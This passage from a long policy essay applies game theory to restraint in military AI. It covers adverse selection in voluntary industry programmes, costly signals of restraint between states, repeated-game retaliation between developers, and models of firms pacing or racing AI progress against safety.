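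Firms that polluted more than their peers and firms in dirtier lines of business were more likely to be members. King and Lenox had predicted this because such firms stood to gain the most from the programme's protection. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a member could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so the programme attracted firms with a real interest in improvement as well as firms seeking protection.

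Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members after allowing for size and type of business, as moral hazard would predict. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude only that they found no sign of the programme speeding up its members' progress. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

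The programme did not unravel. The number of participating firms in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and King and Lenox found no evidence that clean firms were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, suggests that leading firms such as Dow and DuPont stayed because they had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they gained from improving it even if others shirked. In the example of the list, the equivalent would be developers who themselves benefit greatly from keeping the list going. Lenox also describes "loners", firms that reduce pollution by themselves and may stay out because membership would harm their reputation. If so, some of the cleanest firms were missing from the start, and a study of departures would not detect this.

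Lenox and Jennifer Nash then compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. By Lenox's account, dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. This fits the calculation about an entry standard, because a credible threat of expulsion discourages the worst firms from joining. But Lenox presents the explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

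Later evidence complicates the case against Responsible Care. Members' plants appear to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants during the 1990s, even though their pollution record was poor. The programme also changed. Yosie, a defender of the programme, answered its critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification.

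From 2005, members had to have an outside party certify their compliance. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members before and after that change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it does not support the idea that certification was what the programme had lacked.

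It is uncertain how far this applies to military AI. King and Lenox could identify the dirty members only because they studied one of the most closely measured industries in the United States, and they warn that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many others. No public register records how armed forces use each developer's models. A pledge by AI developers could therefore attract the least restrained ones without anyone being able to show it.

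### When the buyer prefers less restraint

The public in the list example cannot see how restrained a developer is, but the military customer can, because the contract states the limits. Restraint therefore loses the developer business, since a customer that wants fewer limits chooses a developer that has fewer. The Pentagon showed this preference when it demanded "any lawful use."

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ministry scores each bid as the model's quality minus w times the developer's restraint. Developer A has quality 1 and restraint 0.6, and developer B has quality 0.8 and restraint 0.2. If w is 0.25, A wins 0.85 to 0.75. If w is 1, B wins 0.6 to 0.4. The winner changes at w = 0.5, so a developer with a better model can keep some limits and still win, but only if the ministry penalizes them lightly.

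Akerlof distinguished his argument from cases like this. He compared lemons with Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but noted that people can presumably tell good money from bad, whereas a car buyer cannot tell a good car from a lemon. Yet he also used the term "adverse selection" loosely, writing that insurers "do their own 'adverse selection'" when they sell group policies through employers, because people must be reasonably healthy to hold a job. Sahoo and colleagues therefore have a precedent if they use the term to mean that buyers and funders pick the less restrained.

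Still, the two mechanisms call for different remedies. Buyers in Akerlof's market would pay more for good cars if they could recognise them, so better information helps the sellers of good cars. A ministry that dislikes restraint is already getting what it wants, and the harm falls on other people. More information would only help it find the least restrained supplier. A public register that verified every developer's limits could therefore save the list of responsible developers, but its most restrained members could lose more military business. They would gain overall only if the public's reward was worth more than the contracts they lost.

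A military buyer may also prefer restraint. Commanders have reason to want systems that do not misidentify targets or fail under pressure, and a developer that tests for longer before release may supply better ones. If the ministry in the example added 0.5 per unit of restraint instead of subtracting anything, A would win by 1.1 to 0.9 even with a model no better than B's. Governments can write such a preference into their purchasing rules. Lenox suggests favouring members of self-regulation programmes when awarding contracts, provided the programmes keep out firms that fail to comply.

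But reliability is harder to see than a clause in a contract. A ministry that wants reliable systems but cannot tell which ones are reliable has the same problem as Akerlof's used-car buyer. It will pay only for average reliability, so developers that spend more on testing will lose money on the sale. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that help in such markets. A ministry could also run its own tests or make suppliers pay for failures.

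Even then, it would reward only some kinds of restraint. Slower development with more testing can make a targeting system more dependable, but refusing to let the military use a model for mass surveillance does not make the model more accurate. The same ministry might pay a developer extra for careful testing but reject it for refusing to allow mass surveillance.

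## How an actor can make a promise of restraint believable

The list of responsible developers unravelled because outsiders could not tell which members really had limits. Restrained members could not have fixed this by declaring that they were sincere, because everyone else could have said the same without giving anything up. To convince outsiders, a restrained actor has to do something that would leave an unrestrained actor worse off if it did the same.

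*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out this condition for job seekers. An employer will pay 2 to workers it believes are productive and 1 to the rest, but cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education does not make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a productive worker only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units. After paying for that education, a less productive worker would keep 0.5, less than the wage of 1 available without it, while a productive worker would keep 1.25. Only the productive workers study, so the employer can identify them. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

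### A promise about a future advantage

Patell and Guest ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against their survival. A decisive advantage here means the ability to get one's way in every domain of power indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI could provide one, but a rival that expected the United States to gain one might start a war to prevent it.

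The following game has the same structure as those in the paper's appendices, but its numbers are invented. State A will soon have a decisive advantage. State B does not know whether A is restrained or aggressive, and must either attack now or wait. If B attacks, each side loses 4. If B waits and A never exploits its advantage, both get 0. If B waits and A exploits its advantage, B loses 20, an aggressive A gains 10 and a restrained A gains nothing. Before B decides, A can promise not to exploit its advantage, and it loses m if it breaks this promise. If A makes no promise, B attacks.

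Once an aggressive A has its advantage, it gets 10 − m by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it. If m is 6, it breaks the promise and is still 4 ahead. If m is 10 or more, it keeps the promise, and B can safely wait. Patell and Guest prove the general result that both types of state make the promise and keep it if and only if an aggressive state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain.

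B learns nothing about A from this promise, because both types make it however high m is. An aggressive A gets −4 from B's attack if it stays silent, but at least 0 if it promises, since it can always keep its word.

The two types separate only if an aggressive A would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Suppose it expects B to catch up and threaten it later, and counts this as a loss of 5. Keeping a promise gives it −5, worse than the −4 from an attack. If m is at least 14, breaking a promise is no better than the attack, so an aggressive A stays silent and only a restrained one promises. B then knows which type it faces, but there is a war whenever A is aggressive. A promise that binds both types reveals less about A's type but prevents war.

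### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly promise can therefore work by changing what an actor will do or by revealing what it wants. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often muddled the two until Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished *tying hands* from *sinking costs*. A leader whose hands are tied loses something, such as public support, only by going back on a commitment. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the start and can never recover it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this leaves two kinds of cost unexplored. An actor bears *installment costs* in the future whatever it does. It bears *reducible costs* at the start but can recover them by doing what it said it would.

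The table's examples of sunk and installment costs come from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the other two examples come from Patell and Guest.

| Kind of signal | When the actor pays | AI example | Result in the appendices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Both types keep the promise if breaking it costs at least as much as it gains |
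| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | The types never separate |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Long-running verification of AI systems | The types never separate |
| **Reducible costs** | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | AI chips held in a country that can seize them | Same condition as for tying hands |

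Sunk costs fail because an aggressive state would accept larger ones than a restrained state would. In the game above, persuading B to wait saves a restrained A from an attack that would lower its payoff by 4, so A would accept a sunk cost of up to 4. An aggressive A would avoid the same attack and also gain 10 later, so it would accept up to 14. This is the reverse of Spence's example, in which the signal was easier to send for the people who deserved to be believed. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Assuming that an aggressive state dislikes leaving its advantage unused does not help with either kind of cost, because the state bears the cost whether or not it exploits the advantage.

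Reducible costs have an advantage over tying hands because they do not depend on anyone disapproving of a broken promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. But if the reducible cost is a deposit returned on a fixed date, the United States can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing AI chips abroad indefinitely while American users run them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to retake them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

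Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults. Each read that country X had threatened to go to war with country Z over territory, at a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost increased. With the other three kinds, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0. A cost of 10 raised the rating from 3.42 to 4.27 for sunk costs and from 4.45 to 4.91 for tied hands. The increase for installment costs was not statistically significant.

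These results are weaker evidence for reducible costs than they look. A signal that costs nothing is equivalent in all four experiments, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording mattered more than most of the costs did. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands had almost the same rating. The experiments also concerned threats, and a state that promises restraint has a different incentive to bluff. The ratings do not show that sunk costs would reassure a rival who had thought about that incentive.

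### When power or intentions change

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) gives a more hopeful account of how states come to trust each other. Two trustworthy states can reassure each other by cooperating on something small before moving on to something important, if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, and a hostile state's payoffs for these outcomes are reversed. Either gets −1 if its partner exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, which is too low for cooperation in a single round. These payoffs imply that a hostile state will reveal itself by not cooperating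 in the first round if that round's stakes are at least 40% of the second's. A benign state will risk cooperating if the first round's stakes are no more than 67% of the second's. Between those limits, only benign states cooperate in the first round. If each state thinks the other has only a 10% chance of being benign, the limits are 20% and 25%, so reassurance is still possible but the states have to choose the stakes much more precisely.

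Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated less often than predicted, and low initial trust hindered them considerably, although in theory the right stakes should overcome any level of distrust.

Small steps also work only if a hostile state prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. A decisive advantage makes the later gain so large that waiting is nearly always better. If the first round's stakes were 1% of the second's, a hostile state would have reason to pose as benign unless trust was 0.5% or lower.

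A promise has to hold in a future where the state that made it is far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If A's gain from exploiting its advantage turns out to be 30, a penalty of 10 for breaking the promise no longer restrains it. The penalty may also matter less to A by then. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need those dealings. A deposit that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

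Patell and Guest's type shift problem is that intentions can change after the signal. A restrained government may lose an election, or its leaders may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. In the last appendix, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A turns aggressive with probability p. With the numbers used here, B expects to lose 20p if it waits and 4 if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most 20%.

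This calculation is correct for a promise that an aggressive state would break, but they apply it to the tying-hands outcome, where breaking the promise already costs enough to bind an aggressive state. If A's new leaders are no more aggressive than the model allows, they will keep the promise too. The new leaders endanger it only if they value dominance more than A allowed for when it set the cost, for instance if they value it at 15 and breaking the promise costs 10. A type shift then does the same damage as a power shift, and the remedy is a larger margin of safety.

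Institutions can also make it harder for new leaders to act alone. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more say over first strikes and more information about the Pentagon's most secret programmes. The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and be over in hours.

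### Removing the option

A *foreclosure guarantee* makes a promise impossible, or nearly impossible, to break. Because it does not depend on consequences for breaking the promise, it would hold no matter how powerful the state became or who led it. For example, the United States could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to design them regardless of who asks.

No developer can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply undo its training to refuse. B would have to check that the American systems it knew about complied and that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a compliant system could contribute to research that led to a decisive weapon, or help build a successor without the guarantee.

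Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner would have a reason to fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that shuts itself off when it enters a certain country's airspace is more practical, because it only has to detect its own location. But either kind would do little to reassure B if most of A's arsenal remained unrestricted.

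A state can also use laws or algorithms to bind itself to a rule about when to send signals. According to *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), such a state needs only the least burdensome signal available, because the burden no longer has to discourage imitation. The state is still free to choose whether to fight. Using such a rule to signal restraint might show B what A intends today, but it would not settle what A will want once it is dominant.

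### A rival that is unsure

Patell and Guest answer much of this by pointing out that a real rival would be uncertain. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only needs to hold until then. The United States would only have to reduce the rival's fear enough that war does not seem worthwhile, without having to prove its restraint.

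In the game, even a modest signal of restraint can prevent an attack. B waits if it thinks the chance of exploitation is 20% or less. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that A would get it, and a 60% chance that A would then exploit it. The product is 24%, so B attacks. If the signal lowers the chance that A would exploit the advantage from 60% to 40%, the product falls to 16% and B waits, even though it still thinks A is quite likely to be aggressive.

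The argument that imperfect signals can prevent a war is correct, but the margin may be thin. The 20% threshold is the cost of war, 4, divided by B's loss from exploitation, 20. If B believes exploitation would end its existence and counts it as a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 4%, and the same signal is far too weak.

Signals can also backfire. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon, though they think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. In the example, if the signal also raised B's estimate that a decisive advantage is possible from 50% to 70%, the total would be 22% and B would attack after all. B also holds off mostly because it doubts that the danger is real. If AI progress removes those doubts, B's restraint will depend more on the promise at the same time as growing power makes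 the promise easier to break.

### Promises by companies

When a company publishes limits on military use, its audience is customers, staff and courts rather than foreign governments. Tying hands should work better for a company, because the gain from breaking the promise is roughly the value of some contracts, and the company would still need engineers and customers after winning them. A deposit is also more realistic, since a company could place a sum larger than the value of the contracts with a third party and forfeit it if it dropped its limits. The power shift problem returns only if the company expects AI to make it so rich or powerful that it no longer needs anyone's approval.

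Secrecy is a bigger problem for companies than in the game between states, where B always notices when A exploits its advantage. Staff and customers may never learn how the military uses a model under a classified contract. Suppose a company gains 6 by dropping a limit and loses 12 if this is exposed. It then keeps the limit only if it thinks the chance of exposure is at least one half. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal implies.

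The result about sunk costs does not apply directly to companies. An aggressive state has to seem restrained to avoid an attack, but an unrestrained company can sell to the military openly, so all it gains by pretending is a better reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a reputation for restraint is worth 3 a year. A sincere company expects to keep it for five years, and an insincere one expects to be exposed after one. An early sacrifice that costs between 3 and 15, such as turning down a large contract, would then distinguish them, because only the sincere company would recover the cost. If the insincere company could hide its conduct for all five years, the reputation would be worth 15 to both and no sacrifice would tell them apart.

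A government that punishes restraint increases what a company sacrifices by keeping its limits. In June 2026 a national security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A company that keeps its limits under this rule gives outsiders better evidence that it means them. But the rule also increases what the company would gain by dropping its limits, so a promise that was just strong enough before may no longer hold.

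Courts can make a promise harder to break only if someone has both a legal claim and a reason to pursue it. A ministry that wants fewer limits will not sue a supplier for dropping them. If the supplier also wrote its limits on military use into its contracts with civilian customers, those who cared about the limits would have grounds to sue. New managers or owners would inherit the contracts, which would give some protection against a type shift, at least until the contracts came up for renewal.

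## When repeated dealings and shared danger sustain restraint

A company that breaks a promise of restraint may lose staff, forfeit a deposit or lose a lawsuit. Its rival may also retaliate by dropping its own limits. Such retaliation needs no court or treaty, but it works only if the rivals expect to compete again and can see each other's actions.

### Retaliation in a repeated contract

In the contract example, two developers got 3 each if both kept their limits and 1 each if both dropped them. If only one dropped its limits, it got 4 and the other got −2. Suppose the ministry awards a new contract every year, and each developer values a payoff next year at d times the same payoff this year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it makes little mathematical difference whether d measures patience or the chance of another round.

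Suppose each developer keeps its limits until the other drops them, and from then on drops its own for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Against such a rival, a developer gets

- 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d) by keeping its limits
- 4 + d + d² + … = 4 + d/(1 − d) by dropping them

Keeping the limits is at least as good as dropping them if d is 1/3 or more. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma notation, this threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the gain from one betrayal divided by the difference between the payoff from betraying a restrained rival and the payoff when both sides drop their limits. At d = 0.5, keeping the limits is worth 6, compared with 5 for dropping them. The threat to retaliate is credible because a developer that expects its rival to drop its limits does best to drop its own.

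But two developers that always drop their limits are also in equilibrium. Suppose each must choose at the start between the grim trigger and always dropping, and d is 0.5. They get 6 each if both choose the trigger and 2 each if both always drop. If they choose differently, the one that chose the trigger gets −1 and the other gets 5. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a developer should choose the trigger only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. At d = 0.8, a 30% chance is enough.

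Theory alone cannot determine which equilibrium the developers will reach, because the "folk theorem" of repeated games implies that, for any given fraction of rounds, there is an equilibrium with mutual restraint in that fraction. Laboratory evidence narrows the possibilities a little. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, people cooperated less as they gained experience, until they hardly cooperated at all. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), found more cooperation where it could be an equilibrium.

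The threat of retaliation is weaker when both developers know which round is the last. If they know that the tenth contract is the last, neither has a reason to hold back on it. Nothing they do on the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they drop their limits on the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people usually cooperate until the last few rounds of such games, so the argument probably assumes too much foresight. Still, a developer or state that expects the next advance in AI to settle the competition for good has little reason to fear retaliation.

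The rivals must also be able to see each other's choices. *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) sets out the standard model, which assumes that every player sees all past choices. A developer that loses a military contract knows that it lost, but it may not know whether the winner offered a better model, a lower price or fewer limits. If it takes k years to find out, the winner collects 4 in each of those years, and the threat works only if d^k is at least 1/3. At d = 0.8, the threat works with a delay of four years but not five.

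False alarms can also end restraint. If there is a 10% chance each year that both developers wrongly conclude that one of them has dropped its limits, a grim trigger ends restraint after ten years on average. Tit for tat, which copies the rival's last move, is more forgiving. It won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and with these payoffs it requires the same patience from developers as the grim trigger. But after a false alarm, two developers playing tit for tat can take turns punishing each other.

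### Keeping pace with safety

The repeated contract stays the same each year, whereas AI becomes more capable and possibly more dangerous. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would advance AI no faster than safety measures. Several heads of AI companies publicly supported pacing AI this way in 2026.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Safety advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the frontier is level with safety or behind it. Once the frontier is ahead, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead of safety.

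In the paper's main example, each firm's profit grows at twice its own speed minus its rival's speed, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If both firms start level with safety and pace at 0.5, their profits grow at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 per unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at 1, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

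In the example, the hazard starts at zero and passes 0.9 after about 0.28 time units of racing. Because it varies, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it by the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the safety threshold the same value as the varying hazard does. Their Theorem 1 compares this number with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
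|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| **Intermediate** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| **High** | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow faster by 0.5, so they prefer it to pacing together when the hazard is below 0.5. A firm can also secure at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, because the rival can never overtake it. Below this cutoff, no agreement to pace forever could therefore satisfy either firm.

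The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing from 1 to 0.5, the leader gives up 1 in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above a hazard of 1, slowing is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader can avoid the hazard this way only because the danger depends solely on the frontier. If the firms were level, the rival would push the frontier beyond what is safe even if the other firm slowed.

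At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make the other do so. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader level with safety whose rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and both then race, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing at once. If the rival also paces, the same formula gives the leader 0.370. Pacing is therefore worthwhile for the leader only if it expects the rival to pace as well.

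The paper's formulas also show how close this is to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, unlike in the paper, that two level firms each had to choose once and for all between racing and pacing at a constant hazard of 0.9. Racing against a firm that paced would be worth 0.417, pacing together 0.40, racing together 0.345 and pacing against a racer 0.256. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's model, the firms escape the dilemma only because each can respond when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. A firm that retaliates also exposes itself to disaster, but the threat is credible because racing is its best response to a racer.

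Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the frontier is already ahead of safety, they have to pause until safety catches up, losing growth while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same parameters, firms that are level with each other will wait at most about 0.12 time units. If catching up would take longer, they race forever. An agreement that would have held if made early may therefore be impossible to start later.

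Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, since firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 then supports only pacing. If g is below 0.1, the same hazard supports only racing. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

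AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only at deployment, and it brings neither profit nor danger before then. A firm can therefore race secretly for a period L before its rival responds, and by then it has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close.

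Under their Proposition 4, pacing fails at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag when it is at or above the upper cutoff. When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs and the hazard itself is also below the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag.

The paper gives no numerical example, but with the parameters above and a constant hazard of 0.9, its formula gives secret racing a value of 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), where L is the lag before the rival responds. With no lag, this is 0.345, the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a firm that never responds. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.61. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

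| Constant hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.61 |

The less firms fear disaster, the sooner they need to see each other's progress. At the limit of 0.61, a firm that has raced in secret earns about 36% more than it would in a level race, as long as no disaster occurs.

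These lags don't translate directly into months, because the unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is a year, 0.61 is about seven months, but firms would then value a profit a year away at only 5% of the same profit today. If they discount at a more ordinary 30% a year, one unit is ten years, the hazard is 9% a year and the longest lag is about six years. The calculation shows how these quantities are related, but not how much secrecy real companies could tolerate.

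Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator of AI models, such as METR, track their research from within. States could also pay to monitor each other, but Gan (2026) warns in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growing computing power shortens the time to respond to a secret advance. Openness does not guarantee pacing, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

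In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing but never restart. Each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, and fears that the rival is of a type that will never stop. Faster news can do harm in this setting, but if news travels too slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium even between firms that trust each other completely, because the rival would respond too late to make stopping worthwhile.

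When trust is limited, faster news that a rival has stopped can help or hurt restraint, depending on how much faster it is. In one of their cases, each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at only about 8%. If news takes 3 time units on average, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop at the same moment. If it takes 1 unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, while a larger one would make the agreement unnecessary.

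### How much each racing motive contributes

In these models, firms race both because they want to get ahead and because they bear only part of the danger they create. Gan estimates how strong each motive is in the model of AI labs discussed earlier, in which one lab's restraint only partly slowed its two rivals.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the industry's danger for a lab to accept it. The cumulative hazard over the race is 1.39, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly cost of waiting. A lab racing two others requires a reduction of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is the cost of waiting, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and 0.075 comes from the contest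 for a commercial prize.

The contest looks less dominant when Gan measures its effect on the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% under racing and 6% under the common rule. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the chance would fall to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. But if each lab first counted all the hazard from its own research, the chance would already fall to 33%, leaving the contest to explain only 39% of the gap. The motives multiply each other, so the share each explains depends on which one Gan removes first.

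| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk under a common rule** | 6% | 4% |
| **Part of the gap due to the contest, if Gan removes it before the other motive** | 91% | 69% |
| **Part due to the contest, if Gan removes it afterwards** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of the two** | 65% | 44% |

These shares come from an assumption, not from measurement. Gan assumes that racing labs use half their computing power to make AI more capable, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any of that use of computing power that the other motives cannot explain.

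Buyers may be able to influence the race. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. A defence ministry might have a similar effect on the part of the prize it controls by dividing its orders among several suppliers instead of giving them all to whoever arrived first.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether better safety work encourages restraint. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid all danger by keeping capabilities level with safety, so faster safety progress makes a safe path more profitable. In Gan's model, no path is entirely safe, and safety work makes extra speed less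 dangerous. Which model is more accurate depends on whether safety research can ever make a system entirely safe.

### When the harm falls on other people

Pacing works in these models because disaster would ruin the competitors themselves, but military AI can also do great harm to people who are not competitors. If a developer's AI helps a government monitor its citizens, the citizens are harmed, not the developer or its rival. If an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers, its manufacturer may lose nothing. Warring states may even build such weapons in order to harm each other.

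In the repeated contract, the patience needed to sustain restraint depends on how much the developers care about the harm. Each developer counted it as a loss of 2 if the military obtained an unrestricted model. If that loss is h, a developer gets 6 − h by dropping its limits alone and 3 − h if both drop them, while mutual restraint gives it 3. The patience needed for a grim trigger is then 1 − h/3, which is 1/3 when h is 2, 2/3 when h is 1, and 0.9 when h is 0.3. If the developers don't care about the harm, no amount of patience is enough, because retaliation would leave them no worse off than mutual restraint.

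The same reasoning applies to pacing. If only some disasters end the firms' profits, while the rest hurt outsiders and leave the firms in business, firms respond only to the hazard they bear themselves. With the earlier parameters and a total hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible only if at least 56% of disasters would strike the firms. If the total hazard were 9 and the firms bore 5% of it, they would respond to a hazard of only 0.45 and would race, even though disasters were ten times as frequent. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to support if firms take losses to society into account. Liability for damage, or staff who refuse to work on harmful systems, could have this effect by making outsiders' losses costly to the firm.

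Rival states share some military dangers. Each side's automated systems might misread the other's movements and start a war that neither government wanted, or turn a small clash into a large one. Both would suffer, so each has a selfish reason to want such systems tested properly and kept under human control. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

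In their model, the risk of disaster depends only on the leader's technology, but a badly tested system could start an accidental war even if it belonged to the weaker side. Suppose, in a variant not in the paper, that each state that gets ahead of safety adds 0.45 to the hazard, so that two racing states still face 0.9, and the other parameters are unchanged. A state that races alone now faces only half the danger of a joint race, and against a rival that never responds, racing is worth 0.513 instead of 0.417. Pacing is still an equilibrium if each state sees the other's progress quickly, but the longest lag at which this holds falls from 0.61 to 0.20. Shared danger of this kind still supports restraint but leaves less room for secrecy, which is a serious weakness when the programmes are military.

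Shared danger also supports some limits more than others. A rule that no software may launch a missile without human approval protects both states from an accident, so each gains if the other follows it. A company's refusal to help its government with domestic surveillance protects neither a competing company nor a foreign rival. A competitor that takes over the work does not increase any danger to itself, so the prospect of disaster gives it no reason to refuse.

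## Voluntary agreements backed by sanctions and monitoring

A competitor with little to fear from its rivals' accidents may still agree to hold back if the rivals agree too and anyone who breaks the agreement is penalized. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) brought such agreements into models of AI races in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, calling them voluntary commitments. Joining is optional, but members who break the agreement face sanctions, unlike a company that merely announces limits.

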